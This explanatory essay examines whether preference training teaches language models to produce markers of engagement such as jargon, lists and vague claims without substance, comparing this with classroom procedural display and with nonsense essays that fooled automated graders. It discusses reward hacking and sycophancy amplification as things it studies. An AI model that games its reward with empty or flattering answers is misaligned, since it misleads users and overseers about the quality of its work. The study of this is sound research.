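# When language models learn to look engaged with a task instead of doing it

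## How preference training works, and what counts as display

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text, especially for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving advice or commenting on an essay. People or other models compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more common. But each judgement depends on what the judge noticed. Good analysis tends to come with visible features like technical vocabulary, a list of points or a stated objection, and a writer can produce any of these without doing any analysis. The question is whether preference training rewards these features more than the analysis itself.

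Suppose a student asks for feedback on a paragraph arguing that a new cycle lane made a street safer, because cyclists had 20 accidents there in the year before the lane opened and 15 in the year after. The paragraph mentions in passing that roadworks closed the street for six months of the second year. Here are two invented replies.

> The causal claim needs closer scrutiny. The analysis should address possible confounding variables more fully, the evidence could be stronger, and a sceptical reader may question the mechanism.

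> The street was closed for half of the second year, so those 15 accidents happened in six months. Your figures therefore show accidents rising from about 1.7 a month to 2.5, rather than falling.

The bulleted reply looks like criticism, but it would fit almost any essay that makes a causal claim, and a student who had read it could still hand in the paragraph believing that the street had become safer. The roadworks reply applies only to this paragraph and settles the matter. A *marker* is a visible feature of an answer that usually goes with good analysis but can appear without it. *Substance* is correct, specific content that changes what the reader knows or can do, and so contributes to the task. *Display* means markers without the substance they usually accompany. These terms describe text, not a model's intentions. Markers are not a fault in themselves, since the roadworks point would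 be just as useful as the first item in a list. Substance also comes in degrees. The phrase "confounding variables" points vaguely towards the roadworks, and a student who already had a suspicion might take the hint.

Display differs from lying because nothing in the bulleted reply is false, and most of it is too vague to be false. It also differs from flattery, because the reply finds fault from beginning to end. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of untruthful text from language models, makes similar distinctions. It defines lying as making claims that run systematically opposite to the probabilities the model assigns internally, paltering as using literally true statements to mislead, and sycophancy as insincere praise or agreement that aims to please. Its category of empty rhetoric, fluent text that offers "no actionable or factual insight", is closest to display.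 But participants who judged texts for these faults agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers' impressions are therefore a poor basis for telling display from substance, and it is safer to ask what a reader can do after reading.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Before preference training was used for chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They asked people which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

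The training had three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for another set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Third, the *policy*, the language model being trained, answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. This last step uses no human labels, so the contractors' preferences influence it only through the reward model.

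To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, of answer A. The difference between A's reward and the other answer's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, so equal rewards give each answer an even chance. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This quantity does not depend on why a rater chose an answer. Choosing it for its roadworks point or for its tidy bullets produces the same entry in the data. The strength of the preference is often lost too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes eight-step rating scales that developers then reduce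 to a win or loss.

The policy then maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved: it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the price of moving. Developers need such a penalty because the reward model learned from a certain range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this problem:

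π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the best policy by this standard is the starting model with its answers reweighted. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however good it would have been. Combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that for any two answers, the odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by the raters' preference odds to the power 1/β. When β is small, even a mild preference among raters therefore greatly increases the odds of the preferred answer.

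Two common variations follow the same logic. A language model can act as a *model judge*, comparing answers in place of a person. Developers give it instructions, a question and two answers, and ask which answer is better. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions, in which the judge is asked to consider depth and level of detail, among other things, and to ignore length. In Constitutional AI, a related method, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles. Other developers replace the single verdict with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

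The other variation, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula can then be written in terms of the policy, which lets developers train the policy directly on the comparisons. The optimum is the same as with a separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the method a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights.

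### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the answer with a given marker 60% of the time when all else is equal. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the marker's reward advantage is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the marker by 1.5^10, or about 58. If half of the starting model's answers contain the marker, about 98% contain it after training.

Suppose only one rater in five notices when an answer makes a substantive point, like the one about the roadworks. Those who notice prefer that answer 90% of the time, and the rest split evenly. The answer then wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of comparisons, almost as many as one with the marker. But the fault is hard to find. If the starting model finds it in 1% of its answers, the trained model finds it in about 20%.

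| Feature of the answer | Comparisons won | Reward advantage | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 50% → 98% |
| Point that one rater in five notices | 58% | 0.323 | 25 | 1% → 20% |
| Point that half the raters notice | 70% | 0.847 | about 4,800 | 1% → 98% |

Most of the gap between 98% and 20% comes from where the marker and the point started, since the raters like the marker only slightly more. A point that was already in half the answers would have reached 96%. Twenty times as many answers now find the fault, which the student would surely count as progress. How common the point becomes depends heavily on how many raters notice the roadworks. If half of them had, nearly every answer would have ended up making the point.

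More data would not correct for raters' inattention to content. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in its discussion of raters who work under stress. Independent errors centred on the right answer average out as the dataset grows, but a shift that pushes many judgements the same way remains. Inattention to content causes a shift of this kind, so a thousand more comparisons would only estimate the 58% more precisely. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so the size of any such effect in real systems remains unmeasured.

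The one-in-five figure is invented, but there is evidence that raters tend to miss things. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers while another group marked specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors, which take far more effort to check, lowered them much less. Crowdworkers also marked fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger when an answer sounded assertive.

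Amplification, the other ingredient of the example, has firmer theoretical support. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without the penalty, a 51% majority would lead the policy to give the majority's answer every time. They prove that with the penalty, the policy inherits the starting model's habits (the 50% and the 1% in the example), even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

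The figures assume that the marker adds the same amount of reward whatever else the answer contains, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that answers with and without the marker don't differ in any other way that affects reward. No real system meets these assumptions exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the last assumption in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that optimal training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. A marker that raters like could therefore become rarer if it appeared mostly in answers that were bad for other reasons.

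The researchers studied agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average, and less common on the rest. Selecting for high scores can therefore make a bad habit more or less common, depending on whether the reward models favor it.

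### Three claims that need separate evidence

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score while moving away from what the designers wanted the score to measure. Lambert connects it to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and says that the true objective typically improves along with the score at first and later declines. Display is not always reward hacking, since adding bullets to an otherwise unchanged answer raises the score but may do no harm. It becomes reward hacking once the bullets crowd out the roadworks, or mislead the student into thinking the paragraph has been read properly.

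To show that preference training favours display over substance, one has to establish three things.

1. Graders favour a marker when the content is held fixed.
2. Training against those graders makes the marker more common.
3. The content does not improve in step.

A natural way to test what graders prefer is with a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Reward models do favor particular features, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures several of these biases. A policy won't necessarily exploit them, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers measure such a bias on a fixed collection of answers, while the policy trains on its own answers, where the same features can be correlated differently. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every reward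 has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still produce different policies.

Evidence about spread has to come from comparing the same policy before and after training. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They rightly call this finding preliminary, since the models also differed in many other ways.

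Whether content keeps pace is the hardest of the three to establish, because this requires a measure of content that does not depend on the same graders. The worked example does not help, because the useful point became more common along with the marker. Some early evidence even counts against the claim that content lags behind. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Since InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' examples, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preferences. It does rule out the simple claim that a model trained this way only learns to look better.

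### The case for markers

Lambert makes a reasonable case that much of this worry is misplaced, in reply to critics who dismiss preference training as mere style transfer. "Style is intertwined with what the information is", he writes, and if training makes a model more enjoyable to use, users have gained something real. Lists do help a reader who has four separate faults to correct, and a technical term can replace a paragraph of explanation. A grader who prefers the list when the content is the same may therefore be right, so the first of the three claims does not by itself prove error.

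Markers can also reflect real quality. Lamparth and colleagues, who criticize biased reward models, accept that surface features carry partial information about quality. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either in simple words or in complex, technical language, then checked a sample of the answers for errors. The complex answers were less likely to contain factual errors, so a hurried rater who trusted technical vocabulary would have done better than chance on those answers.

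It is less clear whether technical writing would still be a useful signal if training rewarded it. The models in that experiment wrote technically because a hidden instruction told them to answer as an expert would, and that instruction may also have affected how careful they were with facts. Rewarding technical vocabulary alone would not train a model to take the same care.

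## Classroom lessons: taking part without learning the content

Schools also have to judge learning by features that usually accompany it, such as raised hands, finished worksheets and a quiet room. In the 1980s some education researchers argued that these features are part of holding a lesson, which they considered separate from learning its content. Bloome, Puro and Theodorou (1989) described lessons as *procedural display*, in which teacher and students show each other a set of procedures for interacting, and going through these procedures counts as doing a lesson. Bloome and Argumedo had already used the term in 1983, when they re-examined "academic engaged time" in middle schools, roughly the time students spend visibly working.

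Suppose a class is going over a worksheet on a short story. The teacher reads out question four, a student supplies the missing word, the teacher says "good", and the others write the word down. Everyone has done their part well, but possibly nobody has thought about the story. The teacher needs a student to answer, the class needs the teacher's "good" before it can move on, and at each step they show one another that a lesson is under way.

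Teachers and students both have reasons to keep this going, since a teacher has to maintain order as well as teach. *Student Engagement* (Nystrand and Gamoran, 1990) sums up several critics of American secondary schools who described a kind of bargain, in which teachers didn't demand too much and students behaved in return. One of these critics, McNeil, described teachers who avoided controversial topics and broke complex issues into small, manageable pieces. Bloome and his co-authors made the more general claim that classroom lessons as such need to be understood as procedural display, whether or not anyone is bored or has given up.

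Their argument drew on cultural anthropology and on close analysis of how people interact during lessons. On this view a lesson is a social event, a little like a committee meeting, with rules that people can follow whatever they are thinking. The researchers therefore say that procedural display is not the same as acquiring content or skills, and not necessarily related to it. Students can still learn a great deal in a lesson that follows all the usual procedures, so procedural display covers more than display in the sense of markers without substance. But an observer can't infer learning from the procedures, and the researchers thought this cast doubt on studies that tried to explain students' results by what teachers observably did.

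The student who supplied the missing word gave exactly the answer the teacher asked for, and both may sincerely regard the exchange as good schoolwork, so the description is not an accusation of cheating. Later researchers also used the idea descriptively. For *"Doing the lesson" or "doing science"*, Jiménez-Aleixandre, Bugallo Rodríguez and Duschl recorded ninth-grade students in Galicia, Spain, working on genetics in groups, and examined how the students argued to distinguish doing the lesson from doing science.

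### Two lessons on Homer

Nystrand and Gamoran looked for something other than a lesson's procedures that would reveal whether students were learning. They studied eighth- and ninth-grade English classes (ages about 13 to 15) in 16 middle schools and nine high schools. The schools were in eight Midwestern communities, including small towns, a suburb, cities and Catholic schools. Over 1,100 students took tests and filled in questionnaires in the autumn and spring of the 1987–88 and 1988–89 school years. The researchers also questioned the teachers and examined classroom talk, reading and writing assignments.

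Nystrand and Gamoran distinguish two kinds of engagement. In *procedural engagement*, students go through the motions of schooling: they answer questions, hand in homework and behave reasonably well. *Substantive engagement* is sustained involvement with the academic work itself. An observer can see whether students are following the procedures, but the researchers say it is "exceedingly difficult" to tell the two kinds apart by watching students, or even by asking them what they think about in class. When two students are both seriously involved with a poem, one may look as if she is concentrating while the other gazes out of the window. Nystrand and Gamoran therefore stopped looking for substantive engagement in individual students and studied how teachers and students responded to each other.

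Two ninth-grade lessons on the *Odyssey* illustrate the difference. In one, called the Troy lesson here, the teacher goes over study questions about the background to the story. He asks what the *Iliad* is about, and a student says Achilles' anger. He asks how long the war has been going on, and a student says ten years. This is *recitation*, in which the teacher repeatedly asks a question to test recall, hears a student's answer, evaluates it and moves on. Teachers usually ask three or more questions a minute during recitation. The Troy lesson gets from the subject of the *Iliad* to the relationship between gods and men in eight questions. At one point a student asks whether there wasn't a wall in Ireland too. The teacher says he isn't familiar with that and turns to the next study question.

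The other lesson is about the Cyclops. A student says that Odysseus wants to make friends and get provisions, and the teacher asks, "Why make friends?" Another student asks what happens if the islanders can't provide anything. The teacher calls this an important point and tells the class to wait a minute on it. Later a student wonders why the Cyclops is praying to the gods, and another says she thought the Cyclops didn't believe in them. The teacher joins in with "They don't, but Odysseus does," rather than marking the comment as right or wrong in the usual way.

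Nystrand and Gamoran pick out three features of good classroom talk:

- *Uptake* means building a question or reply on what the other person has just said. "Why make friends?" is an example, and so is the student's question about provisions.
- *High-level evaluation* occurs when the teacher confirms that a student's remark is important and lets it affect where the discussion goes. The teacher did this when she put the provisions on the agenda.
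- *Authentic questions* have no answer that the teacher has settled in advance. They may be open-ended, or the teacher may simply not know. In another class, on the novel *Roll of Thunder, Hear My Cry*, a teacher wrote a student's summary of a chapter on the board and asked him whether she had got everything down.

These features are harder to spot than they sound. When a student in the Troy lesson says that Achilles is "not going to participate in the battle anymore", the teacher repeats the whole sentence and then asks about Greek customs of warfare. Repeating someone's words looks like listening, but anyone computing uptake from a transcript would have to exclude it. By contrast, the teacher who asked "Why make friends?" would have had no reason to ask it if the student had said something else. The Troy teacher could have asked another class the same questions in the same order, and Nystrand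 and Gamoran suspect that he does. The two replies about the cycle lane differ in the same way, since only the one about the roadworks depended on what the student had written.

### What predicted learning

To find out whether the distinction made any difference, Nystrand and Gamoran analysed a literature test from the eighth-grade classes. Every class answered the same questions, but about the books that class had read. Some questions needed only recall, while others needed a deeper understanding.

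| Measure | Did more of it go with higher scores? |
|---|---|
| Time the student spent on homework | Yes |
| Asking questions in class | No |
| Share of the class visibly on task | No |
| Proportion of authentic questions from the teacher | Yes |
| Uptake by the teacher | Yes |
| Lessons whose activities related to one another | Yes |
| Frequent essays | Yes |
| Frequent short-answer assignments | No |

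Students who asked questions didn't learn more than others. Nystrand and Gamoran's explanation is that measures of student behaviour mix the two kinds of engagement. In their transcripts, for example, a student asks about a wall in Ireland, and a tally of questions would count this the same as the question about why the Cyclops prays.

Procedures still have some value. Students who were off task or didn't hand in their work learned little. When the researchers divided the test into recall and depth of understanding, they found that both required procedural engagement and uptake, and that depth also required authentic talk. So a student who never hands in work is probably not learning, but visible participation is less useful for telling which of the other students are.

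The evidence is limited because the chapter gives no effect sizes and the researchers observed teachers' habits without assigning them. Some of the teachers said that good discussions seemed to emerge with particular students or classes. If they were right, part of the link between uptake and scores may exist because strong classes give a teacher more to take up. Testing students in autumn as well as spring helps by showing where they started, but it can't rule out that some classes were also going to improve faster.

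Using these findings for grading raises a further difficulty. Authentic questions and uptake are themselves visible behaviors that an observer can count. They predicted learning in schools where, as far as the chapter reports, nobody rewarded teachers for them. A teacher whose pay depended on authentic questions could ask "What do you think about that?" twenty times a lesson and ignore the answers. Nystrand and Gamoran acknowledge a similar problem with written work. They like position papers, in which students argue for their own views, but expect little from them if the students know the teacher will only mark the spelling.

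Their main example of form taking over is the five-paragraph essay, which many American students learn as the standard way to write exposition. It has an introduction, three paragraphs that each develop a point, and a conclusion. They argue that the format assumes three main points whatever the writer wants to do, so a student with one good argument has to find two more, and a student with four has to drop one. They don't condemn the format outright, since a five-paragraph essay can involve real thought if the teacher responds to what the student says and is flexible about the number of paragraphs.

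### Essays graded by software

A teacher who grades essays by counting paragraphs can decide to read them instead, but essay-grading software can measure only what its developers trained it to measure. Such software resembles preference training more closely than a classroom does, because developers fit it to human judgements.

Ellis Page developed the method in the 1960s, as Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recounts. Page separated the quality that a grader really cares about, such as apt choice of words, from a measurable quantity that should roughly track it, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. He called the former a "trin" and the latter a "prox", for intrinsic and approximate. The best-known system of this kind is e-rater, made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, an exam for admission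 to graduate school. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, explain that e-rater extracts features from an essay and combines them by linear regression:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, such as the number of grammar errors, the length of the words or a measure of organisation. The weights w are those that bring the predictions closest to the scores human raters gave a large collection of essays. As with a reward model, the fit uses the raters' scores but not their reasons for them. ETS itself points out that trained human raters can judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true. But if students who argue well also tend to write long paragraphs with unusual words, a regression can predict the raters' scores quite accurately from length and vocabulary, without measuring the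 argument. Perelman compares this with judging how well read people are by the bookshelves in their house, which usually works but can fail if an interior decorator bought the books by the foot.

ETS investigated the weakness early on. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing, language technology and related fields wrote essays that they hoped e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human graders then marked the same essays. According to Cahill and colleagues, the experts found it easier to raise the score than to lower it. They could raise it by repeating the same paragraphs, or by using sophisticated vocabulary and phrases that signal the structure of an argument. The researchers warned that e-rater might misjudge essays if it were the only grader in an important exam. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a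 short chapter on the same work, adds that later versions of the software could flag essays of this kind.

Perelman, who had directed university writing programmes, wanted to know how little content an essay could have and still score well. In 2014 he and three undergraduates met once a week for four weeks to build the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. They based the design largely on a published description of e-rater's features, and its essays got high scores from all four scoring systems they could try.

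Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice website for the GRE. All scored at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 received a 6. One of those 16 contains the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the website's limit. Perelman reached this length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together, which did not visibly lower the scores.

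These scores show that markers alone were enough for a top mark, but not which markers were responsible, because a BABEL essay combines length, rare words and sentences that mostly parse. Isolating one feature requires something like a counterfactual pair. Cahill and colleagues report that Bejar and colleagues ran such an experiment at ETS in 2014, replacing up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman fairly objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but the experiment still makes it unlikely that a few impressive words alone would raise a student's score much.

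Later scoring systems make the role of vocabulary even less clear. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two neural networks that score essays, using a technique that divides the score among the words. One BABEL essay got 22 out of 30 from one network and 18 from the other. In the network that gave 18, rare words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while common words such as "celebration" raised it. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) likewise found no evidence that complex words earn higher scores, contrary to Perelman's explanation. The systems still failed to evaluate content. When the researchers inserted false claims like "the world is flat" near the beginning of essays, the claims contributed positively to the score.

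Perelman seems to have been right that nonsense can score well, but at least partly wrong about why, at least for these newer systems. This is a useful caution for anyone studying markers in language models, because a grader can ignore content without rewarding the particular marker that a critic finds most annoying.

### Detecting the nonsense

In response to BABEL, Cahill and colleagues at ETS trained a detector to distinguish BABEL essays from essays that people had written in good faith. It used features that e-rater already computed, and it separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 76. Human graders had already given each of the 76 either the lowest score or no score, so the detector did not appear to harm honest students.

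Perelman calls a BABEL detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write anything so incoherent. They also tested a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together, and it could partly distinguish BABEL essays from real ones, depending on the task. Perelman worries more about students who pad their essays and memorise lists of long words, and a BABEL detector would probably miss them.

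He also noticed that the underlying scores in the ETS paper remained high. The updated e-rater still gave a 5 out of 6 to about three quarters of one set of 20,000 BABEL essays, written to a task for future teachers. It gave a 5 to almost all the nonsense essays when the task, from an English proficiency test, was to compare sources. In an important exam, a human would typically review a flagged essay, so these scores wouldn't be final. But the flag doesn't change the scoring formula, so an essay that makes slightly more sense than BABEL's and avoids the flag would still benefit from the same weights.

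Human graders also limit the damage this can do. When Perelman wrote, at least one trained person scored every GRE essay alongside e-rater, and a second person scored it if the two disagreed. The human graders would presumably have failed a BABEL essay. His experiment therefore shows what e-rater measured, but it is little evidence of how often nonsense succeeded in the real exam.

There are some signs that students adapt to the grader. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. One possible explanation, they suggested, was that coaching schools there have students memorise large chunks of text, which e-rater would score highly for grammar and organisation but a human might notice was off topic. Perelman offers another possible explanation, that e-rater misses many errors with articles like "a" and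 "the". Students are coached for human graders too. Perelman recalls a 1983 report about placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

Test makers are still working on the problem. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a detector trained on answers that were each labelled once by a human annotator. The researchers had originally used three categories but lost that dataset under their company's data retention policies, so they couldn't report how well annotators agreed on them. If another annotator would have labelled the answers differently, high accuracy against these labels would be weaker evidence that the detector can identify inauthentic answers.

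### From students to language models

The comparison with language models works best for the grader. An observer at the back of the classroom sees the same hands go up whether or not anyone is thinking about Homer, and e-rater computes the same features whether or not an essay makes sense. A reward model can have a similar limitation, which is worse in one respect because preference training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, without anyone having to know what that is. Perelman's team, by contrast, needed a published list of features, and students have to rely on coaching schools and guesswork.

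A reward model, however, is much better than e-rater at processing text. It is a language model, so it processes the words of an answer in order, together with the prompt. It could in principle score the roadworks reply higher because the arithmetic is right, which is impossible with a count of rare words. Researchers therefore have to measure how much reward models respond to content, rather than assume they ignore it as much as e-rater did in 2014.

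The comparison between the student and the model is much weaker. Students want things such as a decent grade, less work or not to look foolish in front of their friends, and the bargain that critics described in the 1980s makes sense only because of these aims. A student may also know that she hasn't understood the chapter. Preference training can explain a model's empty answers without assuming that the model wants to save effort or knows the answers are empty. If raters reward a marker of engagement, it spreads because training makes answers that contain it more likely.

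Teachers and students also produce procedural display together, and either side can change it while it is happening. The student who asked about the provisions changed the course of the Cyclops lesson because the teacher let her. In the standard form of preference training, the reward model scores finished answers and its standards stay fixed while the policy trains, so there is no similar give-and-take between them. A closer parallel might occur later, when someone uses the trained model. A student who asks a chatbot for feedback on an essay, receives a few serious-sounding remarks and thanks it has gone through all the steps of getting feedback, whether or not the remarks had anything to do with the essay.

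## Jargon, lists and vague claims: what reward models prefer

To test a reward model with a counterfactual pair, researchers have to change only one feature of an answer, which is difficult. An editor who adds technical terms to the reply about the roadworks may also tidy a clumsy sentence, and the reward model's score then reflects both changes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* deals with this using a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer with more of one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result with the jargon taken out. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Since GPT-4o had edited both, other effects of its editing, such as smoother grammar, should appear in both and largely cancel out.

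The researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user's opinion, and vagueness. They illustrate each with a pair of answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. In the vagueness example, one answer explains that exercise reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The other describes broad benefits to weight, body composition, health and well-being. The vague answer mentions more benefits and contains nothing false, but it doesn't explain how exercise produces them.

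Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Those for flattery contained an opinion, for instance that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness were about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and their expectations may have affected the result. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the pairs. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged them.

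### Where people and reward models disagreed

The researchers use two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model chose the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differed from the human majority's:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs, and mᵢ is 1 if the model chose the version with more of the feature in pair i and 0 otherwise. hᵢ records the human majority's choice in the same way. A high skew isn't a fault if people have the same preference. Equal skews don't guarantee agreement, since a reward model and a group of people could each choose the version with more jargon half the time and still disagree on every pair.

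| Feature | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% |

Lists had by far the highest skew and the lowest miscalibration, about 15%. If people and reward models had each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for lists, and there is little sign that the reward models distinguished questions that suited a list from those that didn't.

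Reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, while people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The reward models didn't favor jargon, but they rejected it much less often than people did. Their miscalibration on jargon, meaning how often they disagreed with people, was above 50%. Unrelated choices at these two rates would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices were no guide to which version people preferred.

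Miscalibration for vagueness was also above 50%, but here the two versions differed in content. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to mention many aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them, so the vague version has less substance. This makes it a poor test of the marker alone but a more worrying result, because the reward models tended to choose the answer that would teach a reader less. Formatting may partly explain this. In the one full example that the researchers print, the vague answer uses labelled points such as data and evaluation, while the specific answer is in ordinary paragraphs.

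The length pairs have a similar weakness. The padded answer about exercise also mentions 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone, so it contains slightly more information. People still preferred the shorter version in about two thirds of pairs, but the judges often disagreed. The reported agreement was 71.9%, with a unanimous vote counted as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. All three judges therefore agreed on only about 16% of the pairs, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. People probably do prefer the shorter answers overall, but the majority vote on any one pair is unreliable, and some of the measured miscalibration must be noise in the human votes.

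The model judges also differed from people's preferences, most of all on length and vagueness. They chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The researchers also measured how well differences in the five features between two answers predicted which answer won. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured the features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which moderately favoured them. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in choices, so much of the rest could depend on content.

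### From a small skew to a strong preference

The reward models presumably learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The answers could also differ in content, so the lists may have won partly because better answers tended to be lists.

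A reward model can turn such a mild tendency into a near-certain choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.64, and a 54.4% win rate to an advantage of 0.18. If a reward model learned exactly these averages and then scored two answers that were identical apart from the jargon, the answer with jargon would score higher every time. The higher score wins however small the gap, so raters who were almost indifferent can produce a skew of 100%.

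Reinforcement learning also amplifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, a reward advantage of 0.18 for jargon would raise the share of answers containing it from half to about 85%.

The reward models chose jargon less than half the time, though, so they can't simply have learned the average preference in their training data. They must have learned something that counted against the jargon-heavy rewrites, perhaps that these rewrites were a poor fit for everyday questions. Predicting a reward model's preferences from tallies of its training data is therefore risky.

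Reward models can become biased from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), reward models developed substantial format biases after researchers added biased comparisons amounting to less than 1% of the data to a balanced dataset, and policies then exploited those biases. So few examples probably have this effect because most pairs of answers don't differ in the format in question, so a few hundred one-sided examples may be most of what the reward model has to learn from about that format.

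The same sensitivity makes reward models fairly easy to repair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature. For lists and jargon, the training also included some ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the skews of reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

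Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. It fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose slightly for lists and flattery, also within the margin. The marker was always on the losing answer in the counterexamples, so the reward models learned to count it against an answer, when ideally it would not affect the score. This works for jargon, which people disliked in these pairs, but could easily overcorrect for lists.

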